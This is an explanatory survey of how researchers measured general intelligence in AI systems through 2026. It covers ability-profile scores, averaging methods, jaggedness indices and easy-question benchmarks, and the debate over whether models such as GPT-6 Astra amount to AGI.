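Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. Training took about 300 hours on one graphics chip for each model under study, compared with four seconds on a laptop for the program that used ratings. The language model also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something about difficulty that carries over from one kind of question to another.

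Accuracy still fell as questions became less familiar, most of all for reasoning models. Even the "new" benchmarks consisted of text questions whose answers a computer could grade. The results don't show that the method could predict whether an agent will finish a week of design work, which may depend more on recovering from mistakes than on the hardest single step.

In *Scales++*, a separate team at Thomson Reuters (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used ratings on 16 of the dimensions to choose a small, varied sample of questions from a larger test. They estimated models' full scores on a collection of six benchmarks from 0.25% of the questions, with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. This is easier than predicting performance on a new benchmark, because the sampled questions come from the test whose score is being estimated.

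## 2025 and 2026: comparing ability profiles with people

A general factor describes how AI systems differ from one another, but not how they compare with people. In 2025 and 2026 several research groups made that comparison by scoring abilities such as memory, reasoning and vision separately. The best-known attempt gave GPT-5 a score of 57%, where 100% would count as AGI, and no points for storing new memories. The separate scores are more informative than the totals, which depend heavily on which abilities are included and how the scores are averaged.

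### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks had earlier led the work on MMLU, and his co-authors include Gary Marcus, who argued in 2023 that reports of AGI were exaggerated.

To turn the definition into a score, Hendrycks and his co-authors used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Psychologists built the theory from a century of factor analysis of mental tests, and most major one-on-one intelligence tests now follow it. Its three levels are the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and his co-authors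 dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, and made ten domains out of the rest, each worth up to 10 points.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, everyday facts | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
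| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a list as it changes | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story or a correction later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising and producing images, spatial puzzles | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
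| Speed | Reading speed, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing accounted for 19 of the 30 points gained between the two models. Speed and the two kinds of long-term memory contributed none.

GPT-5's 57% is its share of the available points, not the percentage of adults it beats or the percentage of their work it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that the score doesn't directly predict automation. They describe the tasks a system should be able to do instead of setting fixed questions, and anyone can check those tasks by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes the measure harder to train for, but two careful testers could reach different totals.

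*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with taking its domains from a theory that AI researchers can't revise to suit themselves. It also lists questions the theory leaves open, including how to adapt human tests to machines and how to weight and combine the domains. The definition also leaves open whether doing a task when prompted is enough.

Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, published in November, used the 2025 figures. The profile is therefore a year or more out of date.

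### Memory storage and learning after training

The tests of memory storage measure whether a system retains something new. For example, one test checks whether an assistant told on Monday to write dates with the day first still does so the following week without a reminder. In others, the system has to retell a story or repeat an exact sequence after a delay. Keeping track of information within the current input counts as working memory instead.

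A language model on its own cannot keep such information after a conversation ends, because its weights normally stay the same after training and its input is not saved. Developers get around this with a harness that writes notes to a file and later puts the relevant ones back into the input. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) distinguishes these external stores from memory inside the model, and describes attempts to use prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to improve how agents use memory. It lists six remaining challenges in making memory reliable, scalable and trustworthy.

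Whether a system should earn points for using a notes file depends on the definition. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how, so they would count any memory built into the product. The 2025 definition doesn't settle the question, so one tester might give a zero to an assistant that looked up Monday's instruction in its notes, while another might give it points.

Notes probably suit some kinds of learning better than others. One sentence is enough to record that a client wants dates with the day first, but it is much harder to write down a sense of which jokes the client will find funny, which a new employee might pick up over several months.

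The clearest evidence about memory in a 2026 model covers only short periods. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score at maximum effort rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, but the model needed that reasoning only until the end of a game. Burnell and colleagues count learning among the abilities that existing benchmarks cover poorly, so it is hard to say how much a current system could learn on the job over a month.

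### What a zero does to an average

GPT-5's total score is an ordinary average across the ten domains, so strengths can offset weaknesses. A system with full marks in five domains and none in the other five would score 50%, and so would one with half marks in all ten.

A geometric mean is much stricter. For ten scores it is

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10).

GPT-5's scores in the ten domains are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. The geometric mean is calculated from the product of the scores, so the zero for memory storage makes it zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 57.1% and its geometric mean from 0% to about 39%.

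Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a strict average is closer to what "general" ought to mean. Human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning draws on working memory and learning draws on durable storage. In engineering, too, the weakest component often limits what the whole machine can do. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages,

average with exponent p = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

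in which a lower p makes weak domains count for more. When p is 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. The final score is the average height of the curve between p = −1 and p = 1.

| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
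| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| **Final score** | **7** | **24** |

Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total. If GPT-5's five points are joined with straight lines, the average height of those lines is (0/2 + 0 + 16 + 50 + 58/2) / 4, or 23.75, which agrees with the final score.

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 rather than 0 because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formulas still work. A mean of 16 is consistent with replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks. With one thousandth instead, the published scores would give a mean of about 31, although no memory test could measure the difference between the two values. The final score is less sensitive to this choice, but it would still rise from about 23 to about 29.

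Fourati also considers an imaginary "GPT-6" that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% on memory storage. This would add 3 points to the ordinary average but more than double the strict score, calculated by the same five-point method, to about 54. A developer who wanted to raise the strict score would therefore work on the worst domain first.

Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model, are closer to the measure's 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the puzzles don't test long-term memory or hearing, and nothing links a percentage of puzzles solved to a percentage of an ability score. Claude Opus 5 had solved 90.4% of ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026, but that isn't good evidence that its ten abilities had become balanced.

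The argument about weak components is better, but how far it applies depends on the job, so no single exponent can be right for every job. An assistant that forgets every instruction overnight would manage a building project poorly, however well it reasons. The same assistant could translate a contract well, and its hearing wouldn't matter.

### How the list of abilities changes the score

Strict averages are also very sensitive to how the domains are divided. The older version of CHC theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, which the 2025 definition splits in two. If the two were recombined and GPT-5's scores of 0% and 40% averaged to 20%, its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 61%, now over nine domains. Its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%, because no domain would have a score of zero.

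*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models* (2026) also bases a generality score on CHC theory. It marks each domain 0, 0.5 or 1, uses different weights, and leaves out memory and speed because it assesses them separately. Without those abilities, GPT-5 would average 77% in the ten-domain table. CHC theory makes the list of abilities less arbitrary than a list of Atari games, but the total still depends on which abilities are included and how they are scored and weighted.

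### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier measures, including the ten-domain score, don't cover all of human cognition and don't compare systems with people rigorously enough. Their framework, from March 2026, also has ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these faculties.

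The two lists are the same length but differ in content. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are three separate domains in the 2025 definition, and they account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. The DeepMind list has no separate category for any of them and treats knowledge of the world as part of memory. It also leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections, although its designers want evaluators to report response times.

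Evaluators would test each faculty with several private tasks in different formats, some easy for people and some very hard. An independent party would check the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults would do the same tasks. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these people the system outperformed on each faculty, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

Burnell and colleagues describe patterns across ten faculties instead of giving a single average. In one pattern, a system falls below the human median on at least one faculty and will probably struggle with some ordinary tasks. In another, it exceeds the median on all ten. The second pattern is a demanding standard. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 among people, roughly what psychologists find between mental tests, and scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in 11 would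 be above the median on all ten. For the same reason, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would outscore half the sample on any one faculty, but only about one person in 11 on all ten.

The profiles that accompany the framework describe hypothetical systems. Real ones are hard to produce mainly because there are too few good tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google and its data-science site Kaggle held a contest for new tests from 17 March to 16 April 2026. It covered these four abilities and executive functions, which Burnell and colleagues added. The prizes totalled $200,000, and the organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June. Even with excellent tests, a profile would also require a large sample of people to take them.

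Missing tests can hide weaknesses that matter to users. In late November 2026, thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* complained that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. Such a problem might not show up at all in an ability profile that leaves out social cognition.

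### Putting a number on jaggedness

A profile shows where a system is strong and weak. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven it is. They begin by placing each result on a human scale:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. The researchers cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman skill can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index, J, is then the standard deviation of the model's z-scores:

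J = √(average over tasks of (z − average z)²).

Their example uses two Gemini models and two tests, the AIME mathematics contest and ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | AIME score | z | ARC-AGI-1 score | z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. It fell by about 0.6 from one model to the next because the newer model improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

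Part of that fall comes from the mathematics test. AIME has a maximum of 15 points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to score higher. A model with full marks on both tests would have z-scores of about 2.5 and 1.6, and its J would still be nearly 0.5. The tests also have different comparison groups, with strong mathematicians for AIME and a broader group for the puzzles. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method and leave measuring real models to later work.

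An index of zero means that a system is equally far above or below people on every task, so even a system that is terrible at everything could score zero. Individual people wouldn't score zero, since everyone is better at some things than others. On two tests with a correlation of 0.5, a person's J would average about 0.4, and that average would be a more useful comparison for an AI system than zero.

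Researchers again have to choose which tasks to test. Lists of cognitive abilities are conveniently short, but nobody has established that they predict how well a model does practical work. Lists of practical skills are easier for users to interpret but much longer. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Morris and colleagues also consider choosing tasks by how people use AI, but usage changes quickly and can only be measured afterwards.

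### Profiles for workplace tasks

An employer needs to know whether a system's weaknesses matter for a particular job. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question by describing systems and jobs in terms of the same 18 capabilities, in four groups: memory, executive control, understanding objects and space, and social and communicative skills. The researchers estimated six AI systems' capabilities with Zhou and colleagues' method of rating what each benchmark question demands. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work.

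The systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families. If this holds generally, a company whose AI system does badly at a task may gain more by giving it a different task than by switching supplier. The employees' answers indicated that different activities relied on a common core of capabilities.

Asking workers what their job requires is sensible, because they know their work better than they can know the abilities of an unfamiliar model, and their answers won't go out of date when a new model is released. But like an ordinary average, the suitability score can hide a system's lack of an essential ability. Suppose working memory has 20% of the importance in a job, and the other abilities have 80%. A system at level 1 in working memory and 4.5 in the rest would score 3.8, while a system at level 3 throughout would score 3. If the job requires at least level 2 in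 working memory, the first system can't do it despite its higher score. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't check whether a system meets such a threshold, and recommend using it to choose what to try in a pilot.

*EverydayBench* (November 2026), a test of ordinary digital work, counts a piece of work as a pass only if its overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, tied for first with a pass rate of 54.55%. GPT-6 Astra passed 49.35% overall but shared the lead in customised deliverables, with 76.92%. That figure would fit 10 passes out of 13, so the lead may rest on one or two tasks. Across all 23 combinations of model and harness, only 32.3% of attempts passed, even though average quality was often high.

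### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026), a test of how consistently models answer easy questions. The name contrasts it with Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier and very difficult benchmark. The test has 544 simple prompts that cover 20 basic capabilities. In one prompt, the model must list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

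The prompts come in 136 families of four variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly across repeated attempts, so a lucky guess or one familiar version isn't enough. DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, gives these figures from the technical report, which covers 18 models:

| Measure | Five best models |
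|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in four tries, by family | 100% |
| All four correct, by family | 80.5% to 92.4% (average 85.6%) |

The 100% suggests that these models can do every kind of task in the exam, though they sometimes make mistakes. The strict score is about what one would expect from small, scattered errors. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. Such errors matter most for agents, which may take hundreds of steps without anyone checking them. At 97% per step, an agent would complete a 50-step task without an error only 22% of the time, unless it corrected its mistakes.

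According to Rojas, errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong attempts, including misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Prompts with images make up 58% of the exam, so their number alone doesn't explain the high share of visual errors.

The gap was much larger on a harder visual test. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) has 17 kinds of task, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions, with five questions each. GPT-5.5 did best of six models, with 9 of 85 questions right (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 got three right. Three people averaged 96.1%. The human sample is tiny, but the lowest score was 94.1%, so a larger sample would be unlikely to close the gap. The models have since been replaced, and this kind of score can rise quickly. Still, Claude Fable 5 was the best system tested on the Remote Labor Index despite getting only three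 questions right here.

### Where uneven competence might come from

Finding out why a large model fails at counting is hard because nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps it performs. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studies small networks on an artificial task in which every step is known.

In each round, the network receives four weights, each placed in one of five slots. Only the total weight in slot 1 matters. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a total in between leaves it unchanged. The switch then sets the odds for the next round. When it is on, a high total has a probability of 1/2 and a low total 1/4. When it is off, these probabilities are swapped. The network has to predict those odds, so it needs to add up the weights in slot 1 and track the state of the switch.

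Tsiokos trained the networks only on the predictions, then checked how much they had learned about adding. A simple program that read their internal numbers could recover the total for slot 1 about 97% to 98% of the time, but the totals for the other four slots only 5% to 10% of the time. The networks had learned the part of addition that the task rewarded. Even in slot 1, misreadings were concentrated near the boundaries between low, middling and high, and only about 4% of the possible boards are close to those boundaries.

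Averaged over typical sequences, the network's predictions were nearly perfect, with an error less than a thirtieth of the maximum Tsiokos had set for a pass. This average hid a failure on some specially constructed sequences, where the network put about a quarter of the probability on the wrong outcomes. That is exactly the difference between the two sets of odds, so the network did as badly as if it had mistaken the state of the switch.

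If large models learn in a similar way, a model trained to get final answers right might learn to count or judge positions only as well as its training problems required. This would fit the results of Humanity's First Exam, but Tsiokos has tested only very small networks and says larger systems have yet to be tested.

When Tsiokos supplied the missing skill by training a network to add and connecting its totals to the predictions, misreadings fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17, but some failures remained even with exact totals. A network that could already add perfectly also began to make mistakes after a single update meant to improve predictions, unless Tsiokos shielded its weights from that update.

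## September to December 2026: claims that general intelligence has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that day that the "AGI era" had begun. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither defined AGI or named a test that Astra had passed. Some researchers replied that general intelligence had arrived years earlier, others that it was close or still missing, and a few that it was the wrong thing to aim for. In November a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of Anthropic's Claude, started a similar argument about superintelligence.

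### What Brockman and Huang said

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He suggested that people might one day date AGI's arrival to about this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

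He was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he guessed that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI. The claim also had no contractual effect, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft no longer depended on AGI.

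Huang said without qualification that AGI had arrived, in a post that The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes as a reply to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This commercial interest is a reason to want evidence for his claim, and Huang offered none. He had also said in March that AGI "has already been achieved", as Kahn reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026). Unless he had raised his standard since then, Astra's release did not change whether AGI had been achieved.

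### What evidence would meet OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. To test a system against this definition, someone would have to list the kinds of paid work, assign each a weight, and compare the system with people at each one, with the system working without human guidance. The system would qualify if it outperformed people at kinds of work that made up more than half of the total weight.

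The Charter doesn't specify how to weight different kinds of work. Suppose office work earns 60% of all wages but takes up 45% of working hours. A system that beats people at all office work and no physical work would be AGI if the evaluator counts wages, but not if they count hours.

OpenAI published no such comparison with Astra. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows, but that score does not measure how much of the economy's work it can do. GDPval covers many occupations but does not test whether a system can find out what a client wants, and the best system tested on the Remote Labor Index by mid-2026 failed most of the projects. A study that covered GDPval's range of occupations and required complete work, as the Remote Labor Index does, could show that a system met the definition if the system outperformed humans on most of that work. Business Standard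 judges that Astra went further towards the autonomy the Charter requires than any earlier OpenAI model. That seems fair, but it is a much weaker claim than saying Astra meets the Charter's definition.

OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, asked which humans, at what tasks and with what tools. She didn't believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, the lack of a stable definition is a reason to withhold judgement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently gone further and called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

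### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published a comparison of Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. The society concluded that none of those tests was generally accepted.

Astra itself had been tested on ARC-AGI-3, where it got a nearly perfect score in one of two setups, and on benchmarks in computer use, software, science and professional work. These included Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 57.2% with tools.

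For two older tests, the Society could cite results only from earlier GPT models. One was Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Astra could probably do as well, but that is an inference from a different model's result.

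The other was the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers can't explain from its design. The test is meant to detect originality, but it might pass almost any output from a neural network, because nobody can trace even an ordinary sentence through billions of weights.

Several of the proposed tests need a body or a lot of time. In the Coffee Test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the Robot Student Test, it has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. OpenAI's launch results included nothing comparable, and the Society noted that Astra had not been directly evaluated on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Astra may or may not have the untested abilities, so these gaps weaken any confident claim about whether it is generally intelligent.

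### The Marcus and Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, had chosen for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. In shortened form, they are:

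1. Watch a new film, follow its twists and jokes, and summarise it without inventing anything.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its characters and their motives.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases.
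6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

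Marcus and Brundage set the pass mark at eight, which the AGI Society describes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The pass mark supports this objection, because a system that fails tasks 7, 8 and 9 can score at most seven, which is not enough to pass. A passing system therefore has to match prize-winners in at least one field. A pass would be strong evidence of both breadth and performance, but hardly any person could pass, so a fail would not show that a system is less general than an ordinary adult.

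Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is partial evidence about task 4, although those games are far simpler than most commercial ones. Claude Fable 5.2's translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is also partial evidence about task 10, which requires a system to handle any proof it is given.

### The view that general intelligence is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas had held since 2023 that AGI came with language models. In a *Nature* comment of February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by applying the same standard to models as to people, who don't have to be free of errors or master every field to be considered generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues thought that leading models already had enough breadth and depth to meet that standard.

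Their argument works well against anyone who treats a single silly mistake as proof that a model isn't intelligent. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, since the best models of 2026 still made mistakes on very easy visual questions. But such failures rule out AGI only if AGI has to match every human ability.

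The comparison with people is weaker for learning. Most adults can't read an X-ray or keep a company's accounts, but many could learn to with a few years of training. A model that lacks a skill may have no equivalent way to acquire it. Chen and colleagues' standard therefore fits people's current abilities better than their capacity to learn new ones.

Forrester also accepts that AGI has arrived, but calls it barely competent. That description is close to "Emerging AGI", the level Google DeepMind researchers gave to the chatbots of 2023.

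### The view that it is close

Shane Legg has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at about 50%. He uses the term for an AI system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, predicted in February 2026 that AGI was five to eight years away, or between 2031 and 2034, according to Observer (2026). The two forecasts could both turn out right, because Hassabis has a higher standard for AGI in mind.

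Hassabis listed four things that systems still lacked. Evidence from later in 2026 bears on each:

- **Consistency.** He wanted systems that don't win medals in mathematics and then fail elementary questions. Even the best models still made scattered mistakes on Humanity's First Exam, DeepMind's own test of easy questions.
- **Long-term planning.** Claude Fable 5.2's eight-day operating-system project was a clear advance, although most long projects lack the automatic checks that helped it.
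- **Continual learning.** Hassabis complained that developers freeze models before release. By late 2026 developers had improved the notes that models keep, but a model's weights still normally stayed fixed.
- **True creativity.** For Hassabis this includes asking the right question as well as answering it. The November proof answered a question that a person had asked in 1859.

Progress was therefore clearest in planning. Whether a system without the other three abilities could still meet Legg's standard depends on how reliably it must do what people typically do.

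### The view that systems don't learn well enough

Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less. Language models do need an enormous amount of text. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words every day for 20 years would take in 365 million. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a small model by the standards of 2026, on 300 billion tokens, several hundred times as many.

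This counts against Astra if the evaluator includes what it read in training, because by that measure it learns far less efficiently than any person. But if the evaluator counts only what happens after a new task appears, Astra did better than people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, using fewer actions. François Chollet's formula takes both into account.

Ben Goertzel, who had used Astra, told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Taken literally, the first complaint would count in Astra's favour, because a machine that could do everything an experienced AI researcher can do would meet most definitions of AGI. The lack of creativity is the more serious objection, but he proposed no way to measure it.

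Marcus's objections concern memory as well as reliability. He co-authored the 2025 definition under which GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. When asked about memory in the Stratechery interview, Brockman replied that it is a detail whether a system remembers through its weights or by writing notes, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. He thought notes had worked surprisingly well.

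Brockman is right that the mechanism shouldn't matter if the results are the same. But the best evidence that Astra learns comes from games it finished within a single run. A fairer test of his claim would be to give an assistant and a new employee the same job for six months, then compare how much each improved.

### The view that "general" is the wrong goal

In February 2026 Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun (formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) and two colleagues argued that AI should specialise. They pointed out that people, the usual model for general intelligence, are not very general. They proposed aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do, and can also do useful things they can't.

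Counting shows why no learner can be good at everything. Three yes-or-no inputs have 2³, or 8, combinations, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules that give a yes or no answer for each combination. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations, and the number of possible rules has more than 300,000 digits. Suppose a learner has been given the right answer for every combination but one. Two rules fit those answers, one giving "yes" for the last combination and the other "no", so averaged over both, no method of guessing beats a coin toss. A learner can do better only by treating some rules as more likely than others, which is a form of specialisation.

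However, the problems people care about are a tiny and fairly orderly part of all possible problems. A system could be useless on nearly every possible rule and still handle all the work in an office. When LeCun made a similar argument in December 2025, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun agreed that they mostly differed over vocabulary.

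Goldfeder and colleagues also raise the factual question of whether one broad system must do worse than several specialists. The evidence is mixed. Gato played Atari games worse than a network of the same size trained only on Atari, but Fable 5.2 beat most purpose-built systems on a simulated robot test, according to Anthropic. Breadth seems to reduce performance more in small networks than in large ones, although chess programs still play far better than general models.

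Their proposal still involves one kind of generality, because an AI that could learn any important skill would need a very general method of learning, even if it then used that method to specialize.

### The Riemann hypothesis and driving

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to almost every complex number s. The function equals zero at the negative even integers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

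On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from basic axioms.

A proof that passes a checker could still prove the wrong statement or depend on a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how members used two tools to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's code was identical to a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The communities certified it as correct on 21 November.

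As of early December, no journal had published a complete, human-readable account. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his expertise in some of the mathematics. Because of Alpöge's guidance, the project doesn't clearly meet Marcus and Brundage's condition of little or no human involvement.

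NDTV (2026) reports that Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on 22 November that this was a strange kind of superintelligence, since nobody had built a "level-5" self-driving car, one that can drive without human help anywhere a person could. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while Musk had billions of hours of training data.

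Some people objected that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours. Even one billion hours is 10,000 times as many, so LeCun's point about efficiency still holds if his figure for the data is right. Others pointed to driverless taxis, which already carried passengers, but only in areas their operators had chosen, which falls short of level 5. But the lack of a car that can drive everywhere doesn't show that the taxis drive worse than people where they operate.

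Musk and LeCun could accept all of these facts and still disagree, because Musk judged AI by its best result and LeCun by ordinary skills that it lacked. Together, the two examples show what the whole field could do in November 2026. They don't show how uneven a single system is, because Claude found the proof and quite different networks drive the cars.

### Which disagreements are about facts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives a way to separate facts from definitions. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess one claim under six approaches to defining AGI. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks.

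| What the approach counts | Is it AGI? | Relevant evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes | Higher scores on most benchmarks |
| Place in a scheme of capabilities | No | No agreed set of tasks for placing a system |
| Profile of human mental abilities | No | No published score for a 2026 model |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No | Astra used fewer actions than people on most ARC-AGI-3 levels |
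| Replacement of paid work | Undecided | Best system tested by mid-2026 passed on under one in six freelance projects |
| Nothing, because it rejects a yes-or-no answer | No verdict | None could change it |

One author chose and scored all the definitions, and he says others still need to test the method. Even so, the table shows why the same evidence led to opposite headlines.

New evidence could change several of these verdicts. Astra's results already weaken the "no" verdict on learning efficiency, at least for small games. A broad trial of paid work could settle the economic question if people first agreed on the weights, and a six-month trial of learning on the job would test Brockman's confidence in notes. But no experiment can determine whether driving should be a required ability, or whether the text a model was trained on before release should count against it.
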